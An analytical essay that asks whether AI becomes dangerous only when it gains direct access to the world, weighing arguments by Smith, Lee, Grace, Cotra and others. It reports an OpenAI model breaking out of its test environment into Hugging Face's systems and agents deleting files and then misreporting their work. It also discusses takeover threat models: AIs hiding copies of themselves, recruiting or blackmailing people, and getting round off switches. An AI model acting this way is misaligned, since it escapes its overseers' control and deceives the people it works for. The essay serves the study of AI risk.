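# Is direct access to the world the point at which AI becomes dangerous?

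## The claim and the background it needs

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and more than a billion people now use AI. In a chat window, a person reads the text and decides whether to act on it. Developers can also connect the same model to other software, so that some of its output immediately deletes a file, sends a payment or moves a robot arm.

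Many people believe that an AI system becomes dangerous once it can act directly on the world, by moving machines or operating software. They consider a system that only produces text harmless, or at least no worse than a library. This is the access claim. Direct access means a connection that puts a system's output into effect without a person deciding to do so each time. A text-only system has no such connection, because its output goes only to a person who reads it.

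Whether the claim is true matters a good deal for policy. If it is, it makes sense to regulate what people connect to AI models and to give little attention to models that can only chat. But if text alone can lead to serious harm, that policy would miss the harm chat-only models can cause.

### Who makes the claim

The economics writer Noah Smith made the claim most plainly in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), published on his blog Noahpinion a few months after ChatGPT came out. He listed the ways humanity could die within a fairly short time (nuclear war, bioweapons, other weapons of mass destruction, mass suicide, extermination by robots, environmental disaster) and asked how a language model could bring any of them about. "All they do is talk", he wrote of LLMs. He argued that they have no connection to missiles or robots, because a model outputs paragraphs and nobody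 would build a launch system or a robot that takes orders from paragraphs, unless they built it in "a very silly way". An LLM can "tell" a human to do things, he wrote, but it has no way to "tell" a robot.

That left two routes to harm that need no direct connection to the world. The first was teaching terrorists to make weapons. Smith thought a chatbot probably could do this, but only by repeating what a determined search of the literature would find anyway. The second was talking people into destroying themselves. He granted that this was "technically possible" but replied that cults and despots already do it, so a weapon that is safe only while nobody falls under a bad influence is already unsafe. He also expected the first smaller incidents to put everyone on guard.

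One reply is about how much a chatbot adds to a search engine and the other is about how well human institutions resist bad advice, so neither is about access. The essay's argument therefore depends on more than the observation that language models only talk. It also depends on talk being unlikely to lead to catastrophe, which a reader could doubt even after accepting the observation.

Smith has since revised his view. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, written three years later, he stands by the old argument only if "LLMs" is replaced with "chatbots" throughout, because a chatbot is a type of user interface, while an LLM is a technology with many other uses. He had missed that computer code is also a language, and that a model can write it from start to finish without human involvement. He now imagines an AI pushing a malicious update to the software that runs tractors and food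 plants, though he ranks this fairly low among his worries, since a rival AI could probably repair the damage. He most fears a terrorist who strips the safeguards from a strong model, then has it write a simulation that designs viruses and a program that breaks into automated laboratories to make them. He still thinks an army of robots is a long way off, because robotics is crude and an AI would have to rely on people for anything physical for years.

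This revises the access claim more than it abandons it. The line has moved from robots to software, and it now separates two ways of using a model rather than language models from a more frightening kind of machine. The change is also a reason to be wary of arguments of the form "these systems have no way to do that", since in this case engineers had built a way within three years.

Other writers draw the line in different places. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the computer security expert Bruce Schneier thinks catastrophic risk from AI and robotics deserves worry because they "affect the world in a direct, physical manner", and because they are open to class breaks, flaws that let an attacker into every system of one type at once. The journalist Timothy B. Lee has also argued that control of physical things is what matters. *Artificial Mindless Intelligence*, from the security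 company Gen Digital, applies the claim to software, saying that connecting a model to actions turns "a system that can be wrong" into "a system that can do wrong things." The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a related claim in *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, where he treats handing too much authority to machines as AI's existential threat. Ordinary readers make the claim too; one complained under a 2026 blog post by the computer scientist Cal Newport that stories of AI doom never explain how it would happen, since AIs "don't have a physical presence".

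The claim is easy to read into arguments that don't make it. The forum post *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023) takes its title from the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz and the military AI in the *Terminator* films. It says that newcomers to the debate are "very focused on the fact that computers don't have arms and legs", and it groups Smith with two other sceptics, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the science writer Michael Shermer, whose own writings make different arguments. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023), Aaronson wrote that he saw "a few too many gaps" in the causal story from a GPT-5 training run to the death of all life. He was asking for a mechanism, and one that worked entirely through persuasion would meet that request. He did not dismiss the idea that advanced AI might one day need safeguards like those on nuclear weapons, and his later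 post on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a world economy about to be upended.

In Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* (2024), Shermer expects any dangerous motive in an AI to become apparent early enough for people to reprogram the system. He quotes an engineer who says disaster also requires that "we fail to pull the plug". His earlier column in *Scientific American* quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, making the same point. This argument relies on access, though Shermer does not put it that way, because pulling the plug works while the system sits in one place. The *Skeptic* article also quotes a scenario in which an AI hides copies of itself on other people's servers. A model that can only send text to a reader would need help to do that.

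A third argument is about motive. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026), Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, holds that even a superintelligent AI would "sit there waiting for some input from us". Kaplan was writing just after an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. He took the episode as support because the model stopped once it had finished the task people had set it. Smith had made a similar point in passing, but Kaplan's argument, unlike Smith's original one, would still hold however much direct access a system's tools gave it.

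The same incident changed other minds in the opposite direction. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) is by someone who had found the case for AI risk intellectually convincing since 2022, but it didn't feel real to them until agents did something in the world. Reactions like this probably explain much of the claim's appeal, but the risk may have begun before or after people became frightened.

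### How text becomes an act

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph. The result is a string of characters in a computer's memory. Generating it does not affect the outside world, and what happens to it next depends on the surrounding program. A chat window, for example, only displays it on a screen.

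Developers can write a program that carries out a model's requests as well as displaying its text. They include in the model's input a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and required details, and they train the model to use a fixed format when a tool would help. The program checks the output for that format. It displays ordinary prose on the screen, but when it finds the format, it reads the tool's name and details and executes the request. This formatted output is called a tool call, and it can be a command or a payment, for example.

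Suppose someone keeps family pictures in a folder called `photos` and has a useless older copy in a folder called `photos old`. They ask a chatbot for the command that deletes the old copy, and it produces `rm -r photos old`. On Linux or a Mac, `rm -r` removes a folder and everything inside it. But the computer treats a space as the gap between two names, so this command removes `photos`, the folder the user wanted to keep, and then looks for a folder called `old`, which does not exist. The right command has quotation marks around the name. (A strong current model would rarely slip on something so elementary, but the example has the merit of being short.)

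Those sixteen characters do nothing in the chat window. A user who knows the system will spot the missing quotation marks, but one who doesn't may paste the line in and lose the pictures. The text-only version is therefore not safe either, but a person still has to act before anything is lost, and can refuse.

Given the same request, a model with a tool for running commands produces the same sixteen characters inside a tool call. The program passes them to the computer, which deletes the pictures before anyone has read the command. The computer also returns an error message saying there is no folder called `old`, which the program adds to the model's input. The model may then produce an apology or a cheerful report that the old copy is gone. In 2026, the software engineer who blogs as aphyr warned about models that delete files and then misreport what they have done.

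An agent is a model run in a loop like this, making tool calls, receiving the results and continuing towards a goal. Many agent programs pause to show the user each command before running it, and many let the user switch the pause off. By the definition above, direct access begins when the pause is switched off, so a single setting can give a system direct access without any change to the model.

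The loop extends a model's reach, but it also makes the model more capable. *The Death of the Chatbot* (Wisdom of Crowds, 2026) points out that a model on its own produces only plausible-sounding statements, and that much of its usefulness comes from attaching something that can check them, such as a compiler. A compiler turns source code into working software and rejects code with certain kinds of error. It changes almost nothing in the world, but a model that can try its code, read the error message and try again gets far more done than one that has a single attempt. Tools therefore tend to raise a system's ability and its reach together, so if harm increases after a company hands out tools, it will be hard to tell which of the two was responsible.

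AI agents are now common. In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), Schneier describes them as "wired into real accounts with real credentials", where they browse, buy things and deploy code. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), Newport says that millions of software developers use them every day. The research group METR measures progress by how long a human would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete, and Kirgis begins a survey of recent advances with that measure in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026). The best agents now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

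### Three questions and three scales

"AI becomes dangerous only once it can act directly" sounds like one statement, but it can mean at least three things:

1. Direct access is necessary. Without it, an AI system cannot cause harm.
2. Direct access is sufficient. Once a system has it, the system is dangerous.
3. Direct access marks a sharp rise. Some risk exists before it, but the risk jumps at that point.

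Someone can consistently reject the first and accept the third. They may think that chatbots do some damage every week and still expect far more damage from the same models with passwords and bank accounts.

Direct access to the world can be enough to make even a stupid system dangerous if the thing it controls is dangerous. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten remarked that an Atari, a games machine from the 1970s, would be incredibly dangerous with control of the nuclear launch codes. That is true, and the danger would not depend on the Atari's intelligence. In other cases, the danger depends on what the system can do with its access. A thermostat has direct access to a boiler, for example, and nobody worries about it.

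Timing complicates the question of whether direct access is necessary. The scenario in *Stuxnet, not Skynet* starts with an AI that advises a company on how to train its models. The advice is good, and the company comes to depend on it. Only then does the AI break into rival laboratories and, years later, turn the drones and robots it helped people build against them. That ending requires direct access, but it is much less clear that anyone had to grant it at the start. One commenter under the post drew the opposite conclusion: if people keep control of the dangerous equipment (the robot factories, the drones, the virus laboratories), the last step never happens. The commenter acknowledged that this could fail if an AI were so good at persuasion or deception that people could not keep that control.

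The claim also leaves open how much harm counts as dangerous. Ordinary harm affects particular people or organisations, and ranges from lost photographs and stolen money to a single death. Mass-casualty harm kills large numbers of people, as a pandemic or a nuclear strike would. Loss of human control means that people can no longer correct AI systems or shut them down, even if no one has died yet, and its worst outcome is human extinction.

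Writers who seem to disagree about access are often talking about different scales of harm. Smith's 2023 essay is only about extinction. He thought a chatbot might let a terrorist find answers twice as fast, but set this aside because it would not affect whether humanity survives. He did not defend "it only talks" as a reason not to worry about what chatbots do to their users. Schneier puts AI in a class with pandemics and nuclear war but does not expect extinction. Newport accepts that agents can do real damage but expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

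The evidence also differs by the scale of harm. One well-documented case is enough to show that a text-only system can contribute to ordinary harm. Nobody has documented such a case for mass casualties or loss of control, with or without direct access, so people debating those risks have to rely on experiments, partial precedents and argument.

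## What counts as an actuator

Whether an AI system can act on the world depends on what counts as acting, and the definition in the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, covers more than most people would expect. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. This is much broader than the use of "agent" to mean a model running in a loop with tools. Actuators are the parts through which a system changes its surroundings. A person's include hands, legs and the vocal tract, and a robot's include its motors. Russell and Norvig write that a software agent acts by "displaying on the screen, writing files, and sending network packets".

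So putting words on a screen is an action, just as writing a file is. One of Russell and Norvig's examples is a medical diagnosis system whose only actuator is a display of questions, tests, diagnoses, treatments and referrals. Its environment is the patient, the hospital and the staff, and its measure of success is a healthy patient at a lower cost. A chatbot that answers questions about a rash fits that description almost exactly. Drake University's AI course, *CS143*, still teaches the definition this way, and its slides list displaying on the screen first among a software agent's actuators.

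By this definition, a text-only system already has an actuator, and Smith's "all they do is talk" describes how the system uses it. But the definition alone doesn't settle the argument. Russell and Norvig warn that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They write that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. Similarly, a definition of an actuator that helps engineers design a diagnosis system may not help anyone decide which systems to worry about.

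### Three readings of the claim

People who hold the access claim rarely say which actuators they mean. On the narrowest reading, only physical machinery counts, such as robot arms, valves, vehicles, and weapons. Schneier's worry about AI with physical effects suggests this reading, as does Brustoloni's early definition of autonomous agents, which requires action "in the real world". Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, point out that this definition excludes software agents.

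The machinery reading is hard to reconcile with cases that *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) collects from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. One coding agent reportedly deleted a website's database and its backups. Another reportedly wiped a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear a cache, and a third allegedly removed a folder with fifteen years of family photographs while organising a desktop. None of these agents controlled a robot or a vehicle. Losing the photographs is a small harm, but the machinery reading implies that an agent without machinery could not have caused it. These cases do not refute the narrower claim that only machinery can kill people in large numbers.

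A second reading also counts actions taken through software, such as running commands, making payments, changing files and sending messages to other computers. Smith ended up with roughly this reading, and it's probably what most people now mean when they talk about AI that can act. It fits the deleted photographs well but is less suited to systems that only display something.

On 18 January 2026, a double-decker bus in Spokane, Washington, hit a railway viaduct. The bus was 13 feet 6 inches tall, and Spokane Transit's *STA Double Decker Involved in Accident* (2026) gives the clearance as 12 feet. Seven of the ten people aboard went to hospital, none with life-threatening injuries. The driver was following a route shown on the screen of the onboard navigation system, which had directed the bus down Cedar Street when the proper route ran under a different viaduct. The system had no connection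 to the steering wheel or the brakes.

The transit agency attributed the wrong route to a defect in a vendor's mapping software, and nothing suggests that a language model was involved. But the case shows that a system can contribute to seven injuries with only a display, and a more intelligent system using the same display would have had no more control of the steering.

The bus driver may deserve some blame for the crash, and did face a charge of second-degree negligent driving. A defender of the software reading might argue that the driver therefore caused the crash, but every harm from a text-only system passes through somebody who reads the text. If the reader's part in the harm always cancelled the system's part, text-only systems would count as harmless whatever happened, and no case could count against the access claim.

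The widest reading avoids awkward cases by counting any output that affects anything. Franklin and Graesser noted the difficulty thirty years ago: if the environment is whatever receives a program's output, and producing output is acting, then "every program is an agent". This reading makes the access claim true by definition, because a system can't do harm through its output without affecting something. (A data centre's electricity use is a harm of another kind.) But the claim then counts as safe only systems whose output never reaches anyone, and such systems have little use. The claim also can't support the argument that chatbots are harmless because they can't act, since chatbots do act on this reading.

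As a claim about harm in general, the access claim is false on the two narrower readings and empty on the widest. I don't think this is reason to dismiss it, because the narrower readings were attempts to describe a real difference. When the faulty delete command appears in a chat window, somebody has a chance to refuse to run it. Whether the output counts as "software" can't explain the difference between a chat window and a tool call, because the command is the same sixteen characters in both.

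### A person who could refuse

Another textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, treats the person as part of the agent. One of its examples is a computer that gives advice, coupled with a human who supplies its perceptions and carries out the task. On this view, the Spokane driver was part of the navigation system's machinery. The comparison is useful up to a point, but a driver, unlike a motor, can see a low bridge and brake.

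The remaining distinction is whether there is a human check, meaning a person who sees an output before it takes effect and can refuse it. The quality of such a check can vary. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik et al., 2023) builds this distinction into its definition of "directness of impact", the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.

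A user who pastes a chatbot's script into a terminal has seen the script and could have declined to run it, so a human check exists. But if they can't read code, they have no grounds for declining, and the check only delays the script by a few seconds. Franklin and Graesser hold that a true agent needs nobody else "to interpret and use its output". This user uses the output, but only the computer interprets it.

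A person can also be in the chain without checking anything. *All About Auto-Trading* (SEC, 2009), an investor alert from the US financial regulator, describes a service that some investment newsletters offered in the 2000s. Clients signed an agreement that let a broker take instructions straight from the newsletter and trade without asking them about the price, security, amount or timing. In a case that the SEC (2005) brought against one such adviser, the instructions went to brokers by email or fax, and clients learned of trades only afterwards. More than 1,200 clients had signed up. The SEC alleged that the adviser had advertised returns of 100% a year while portfolios following its strategies were making substantial losses.

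No AI was involved, and the newsletter produced only text. A subscriber who read "buy" could ignore the advice, but the same word sent to the broker led to a purchase. Even if a clerk at the brokerage read every fax, the clerk's job was to carry out the instruction. The client had a reason to refuse but never saw the instruction, having agreed to the arrangement once, on signing. An AI model that emailed its trading signals to the broker under the same arrangement would have direct access to the client's money, even though its output would still be an email.

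### How good the check is

The Spokane bus driver followed the on-screen route even though he had nearly everything he needed to check it. He controlled the bus, his paper directions officially took priority over the screen, and signs gave the height of the viaduct. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Spokane Transit Authority finds no internal deficiencies*, the agency also found that he had noticed mapping errors earlier in his shift.

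Another driver had noticed the problem that same morning. The Spokesman-Review's *‘They’ll be doomed’: STA was warned ahead of double-decker bus crash* includes a recorded call in which he told a dispatcher that the system was showing "wacky routes and no stops". "If somebody follows part of it, they'll be doomed", he added, and laughed. Hours later, the driver who crashed followed part of the faulty route. Both drivers could have ignored the software's directions, but only the first did.

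The agency's practices made the drivers' check less reliable. After the crash, the agency took about three and a half hours to tell its other drivers to stop using the maps. Buses on six other routes had been passing under viaducts whose posted clearance was lower than the buses' stated height, and they fit only because both figures included a margin. Drivers on those routes had some reason to stop taking the signs seriously. KXLY's *Independent review of STA double decker crash completed* (2026) covers the independent review, which ended in September. The reopened investigation had found gaps in how the agency tracked problems that drivers reported, and a misconfigured alert that should have gone out when a bus left its route. The agency's remedies include compulsory training, a safety stop before the downtown viaduct and checks on the software itself.

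Adam Hart, a nurse at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, described a case from "a few years ago" in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. An elderly woman had arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's protocol required intravenous fluids after such an alert. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. He refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

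The alert was words on a screen, like the bus route, and a person with the relevant knowledge did refuse to follow it. But by the time it reached Hart, a protocol and a superior had turned it into an order, so refusing meant disobeying a colleague. It helped that a doctor was within earshot. A less experienced nurse might have started the drip. This is one person's account, and the hospital would not discuss the case, so nobody can say for certain what the fluids would have done.

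Judging from these cases, a good check requires a person who sees the output in time, knows enough to recognise a mistake, is free to refuse without suffering too much for it, and is paying attention. The user with the script didn't know enough, and the broker's clerk wasn't free to refuse. Hart had the knowledge but may not have been free to refuse. The bus driver seems to have met every condition except paying attention at the moment that mattered.

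How much direct access adds to the danger depends on how well the person checks the AI's outputs. Suppose one output in a thousand would do damage if it took effect, and the person catches a share *c* of those. Damaging outputs then get through at a rate of (1 − *c*)/1000. Without the person the rate is 1/1000, which is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*). Removing a person who catches nine bad outputs in ten therefore makes damage ten times as common, while removing one who catches only one in ten makes it about 11% more common.

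People who disagree about how much direct access matters may be disagreeing about *c*. Moving from a chatbot to an agent adds a lot of risk for an expert programmer who reads every command, but little for someone who already pastes in whatever the chatbot produces. The sum is a simplification because it holds *c* and the number of outputs fixed. In practice, plausible mistakes are harder to catch than silly ones, and a system that doesn't have to wait for anybody can do more in a day.

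Designers can also require a check for some actions and not for others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission, and can often set the conditions in advance. The same agent might therefore move files freely but have to ask before spending money. It would have direct access to the files but not to the bank account, so access has to be assessed separately for each resource. The paper lists "meaningless approvals" among the problems designers face at the approver level. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch, so an observer who learns of a deletion from the logs can only prevent further ones.

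### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is how well a system does a task, and access is whether its attempts take effect. The Atari with the nuclear launch codes has enormous access and almost no capability, and the opposite is true of the strongest model in a plain chat window. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes grading what an agent is able to do on one scale and how much autonomy its owners allow it on another. The capability grade informs the autonomy grade but doesn't determine it.

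Autonomy is harder to define because writers use the word in different ways. Russell and Norvig say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perceptions. Chan and colleagues say autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, which makes it similar to access. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses a now-common definition, the degree to which an agent acts independently of its user, and observes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

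On that common definition, autonomy and direct access can vary independently. A model that works alone for six hours and then hands someone a report is very autonomous, but its direct access may be limited to a few web searches. A model that is asked to delete some photographs and deletes the wrong ones with a single command has almost no autonomy, but it has enough access to destroy them.

Formal authority is what the rules permit. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out levels of authority that run from analysing and recommending, through acting only after a human approves, to acting alone within fixed bounds. The rules grant direct access only at the last level, but practice can differ from the rules. In Spokane, one driver followed the screen even though the paper directions had authority over it. At the Nevada hospital, which describes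 AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment, one charge nurse gave an order based on an alert.

A system can also have access that nobody authorised. The OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face's systems had no permission to be there. A list of the tools a company has given a model therefore covers only the access the company meant to give, and a sufficiently capable model may have more.

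## The argument that control of physical things is what matters

An AI model that breaks into a company's computers has access that nobody gave it, but it still can't lift a box. Timothy B. Lee built on this distinction to make the fullest case that AI becomes dangerous when it gains direct control of machinery. He published *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* in his newsletter Understanding AI in May 2023, a week after Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, left Google to warn about it.

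Lee accepts more of the case for alarm than most sceptics do. He sees no reason to doubt that AI systems will eventually match people at cognitive tasks and perhaps surpass them, and he finds it plausible that they will then speed up their own development. He parts company with the alarmed at the next step, where superior intelligence turns into control of the world. He calls people who take that step singularists, and his own view physicalism. (Philosophers use "physicalism" for something else, the view that everything is physical.)

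His argument comes down to five premises:

1. Taking over the world requires manpower, infrastructure and natural resources as well as intelligence.
2. An AI that turned against people would start without control of any of these.
3. It would struggle to get them through other people, because it would need helpers who work for months or years and keep the work secret, and such loyalty is hard to win from a distance.
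4. It could not do without people, because they keep its data centres, networks and power supply running.
5. Robots that could replace those people are decades away, so a takeover would be slow enough for people to notice and change course.

Lee concludes that people should concentrate on keeping power plants, factories and weapons under human control and rely less on giving every AI good goals, because somebody will always build one with bad goals.

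### From an idea to a bomb

Lee's example for the first premise is Leo Szilard, a physicist who realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could be used to make a new kind of bomb. Instead of building one himself, Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The Manhattan Project that followed took six years, billions of dollars and tens of thousands of workers. When the first bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use them. Lee thinks an AI with an idea for a superweapon would likewise need other people to build the weapon, and would probably lose control of it to them.

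In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts explains why a clever individual gets so little done alone. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes nearly all of this to what other people have discovered, built and organised. Grace therefore argues that we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to invent better weapons than a large project can. She estimates that this expectation is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand, roughly the number of people who worked on the Manhattan Project.

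But Szilard, Alice and Bob are individuals, and software is easy to copy. Lee himself expects millions of virtual programmers, and Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. A hundred thousand copies of a very capable model might do all the physics in the Manhattan Project, but they would still need somebody to enrich the uranium.

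Lee has since put more weight on this kind of obstacle. His 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, calls power over the physical world the weakest link in their argument. The review appeared in Understanding AI as *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to work out the secrets of DNA and could then design living factories for its own purposes. Lee replies that, in their own early chapters, they claim nobody could predict the particular results of evolution, however clever they were. If some systems are that complex, he argues, even a superintelligence has to run experiments on them, which takes time. Constantin, in *Rethinking AI*, no longer doubts that the industry will create fully intelligent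 minds, but she still thinks mastery of the physical world "must flow through interaction with the physical world."

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and that the resulting models will make such calculations about what AI can't do irrelevant. That may be right, and Smith's experience with robots and software is a reason not to trust these calculations too far. But general distrust of them doesn't explain how a design could become a working organism without a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares don't suggest that it could. They disagree with Lee about how many people the laboratory would need.

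### Power that people hand over

The second premise, that a rogue AI starts with nothing, is true only as long as people keep it true. Grace makes explicit that if an AI gets its power from its place in society, as Bob does, that power depends on its affordances, the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that people give it, and people could choose to give it very few.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, bases a general approach to safety on a similar idea. It argues that what matters is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. A very capable system need not be powerful, so its owners can make it safer by limiting what it can affect, even if they can't be sure of its goals. Ways to do this include monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and least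 privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The paper's definition of power closely resembles the textbook's account of what an actuator does, so it covers bank accounts and databases as well as machinery, which makes the argument broader than Lee's.

The AI Futures Project rejects the idea that control can make AI safe without good goals. Its members also doubt that people will be as reluctant to give AI power as the argument requires, because they expect the least cautious users to determine how quickly it is adopted. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. These figures measure influence more than control, since a doctor who consults a chatbot can still ignore it. But they make it harder to believe that institutions will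 understand a system before they depend on it.

Answering readers in the comments at Understanding AI, Lee conceded that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, and that they might lack the foresight and discipline to avoid this. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. One commenter compared holding back robots and automation to burning the bed because there might be a monster under it, and argued that doing so could cost far more than giving AI systems the right goals.

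Lee also has an argument that doesn't depend on physical control. Anyone can avoid losing badly to a chess program by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. Similarly, he expects people facing a rogue AI to have advice from other AIs that are nearly as capable, because rival companies tend to catch up within months. The argument holds only if the leader's advantage stays small and the other systems are willing to help. The AI Futures Project's forecast of rapid self-improvement is a reason to doubt the first condition, and Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt the second.

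### The three hacks

An AI could also take physical power without waiting for anyone to grant it. To see how bad this might get, Lee asked a cybersecurity expert at the Mercatus Center for the most important recent hacks of physical facilities. The expert named three from the previous fifteen years:

- In 2010, a worm, widely believed to be American or Israeli work, slowed Iran's enrichment of uranium.
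- In 2015, hackers with suspected ties to Russia cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians. Utility workers bypassed the computers and restored it within a few hours.
- In 2021, a ransomware attack on the billing system of the Colonial Pipeline closed the pipeline for a few days and caused brief fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States.

Lee found the list reassuring. He wrote that even if AI made such attacks a hundred times more common and ten times more damaging, they would be a nuisance and not an existential threat.

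"Nuisance" is too mild a word. A hundred times the rate of three attacks in fifteen years is twenty a year, or one every two or three weeks. With ten times the damage, the Ukrainian blackout would have affected two million people. Such frequent attacks on that scale would dominate a country's attention. But Lee is right that they would be a long way from extinction, which is what his argument is about.

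The worm's makers wanted to slow a nuclear programme and the pipeline's attackers wanted money, so neither attack shows how much damage someone could do if damage were the goal. The worm also complicates Lee's advice to put safety-critical systems on a separate network, with no internet connection and with workers on site. Natanz's systems were already isolated from the internet, but by most accounts somebody carried the worm in on a removable drive. The Ukrainian case better supports his suggestion of manual override, because people there could still run the grid by hand.

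Kapoor and Narayanan are best known for arguing that AI will change the economy slowly, because companies need years to reorganise around a new technology. When they returned to deliberate attacks in May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they stressed that this offers no protection from misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to go through "the slow process of organizational adoption". They also don't expect governments to keep dangerous capabilities scarce for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are well known and rival states can catch up within months. They would rather spread defences across society, so that safety doesn't depend on a single chokepoint.

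Limiting a model's power by giving it only the access it needs, known as least privilege, works only when its owner wants to restrain it. If the owner is the attacker, the only protection left is the defences around the target.

### Helpers who never meet their employer

Lee bases his third premise on how people come to trust each other. They trust old friends more than strangers, and talking in person persuades them better than a phone call or an email. An AI has no old friends and can't meet anyone in person. Lee allows that it might trick gullible people into sending money or sharing secrets, but he finds it hard to imagine many of them joining a long conspiracy.

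Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this argument in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI isn't trapped on its owner's servers as long as it can interact with users or the internet. It could get people to act for it by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking. With an internet connection, it could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do. They compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They point to the many users who demanded the return of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model given to flattery, after OpenAI switched it off. They also cite a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

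These cases show that text from a machine can get people to act, which Lee doesn't deny, but they don't show the kind of loyalty he thinks a takeover would need. The people at the parade gave up an evening, and the admirers of GPT-4o campaigned in public for something they enjoyed using. An imprisoned crime boss started with associates who already knew him and could punish anyone who let him down. Persuasion experiments don't settle the matter either, since they generally measure people's opinions after a conversation, not whether they would do months of secret work.

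Payment is harder to dismiss, because people who do a job for money needn't be loyal or even know what the job is for. One of Lee's readers commented that they could earn money from remote work and use it to hire people in cities they would never visit, and asked why an AI couldn't do the same. The reader also pointed to a post by Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI systems could defeat humanity by building up enough military equipment.

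Lee answered by supposing that the AI had a trillion dollars and the virtual labour of a million workers, then asking what it would do next. A large factory needs a permit almost anywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive. Skilled workers would realise they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. Building on an uninhabited Pacific island would avoid the permits, but the AI would first need ports and an airport there, and somebody would notice the deliveries. A network of small secret workshops could make rifles, but not the heavy equipment needed to win a world war.

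This is a good answer to the threat of an army, because armies are large and hard to hide, but it is much weaker against a virus. The supplement suggests that a superintelligence might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab", and Lee had already granted in 2023 that an AI might trick someone into making a virus in an existing laboratory. Neither the permits nor the suspicious workforce would be much of an obstacle to a weapon that small. Lee's case against extinction then depends on the AI's need for people.

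### Who keeps the data centres running

Lee wrote that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any superintelligent AI connected to it. People think of electricity and mobile networks as automatic only because they rarely see the staff who repair them.

Some of the people most worried about an AI takeover accept this. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, make chips and construct buildings to house them. Cotra thinks AI systems would have to reach this point before they killed the last person, or they would not survive either.

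Cotra thinks AIs might be able to take over and rule the world while still relying on people for physical work, as kings relied on farmers. Lee conceded something close to this when he and Cotra debated the subject in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). He could imagine an AI running a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. He hopes nobody would put up with it, but he thinks it could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace human workers. AI's need for people therefore makes human extinction less likely but does little to keep people in charge.

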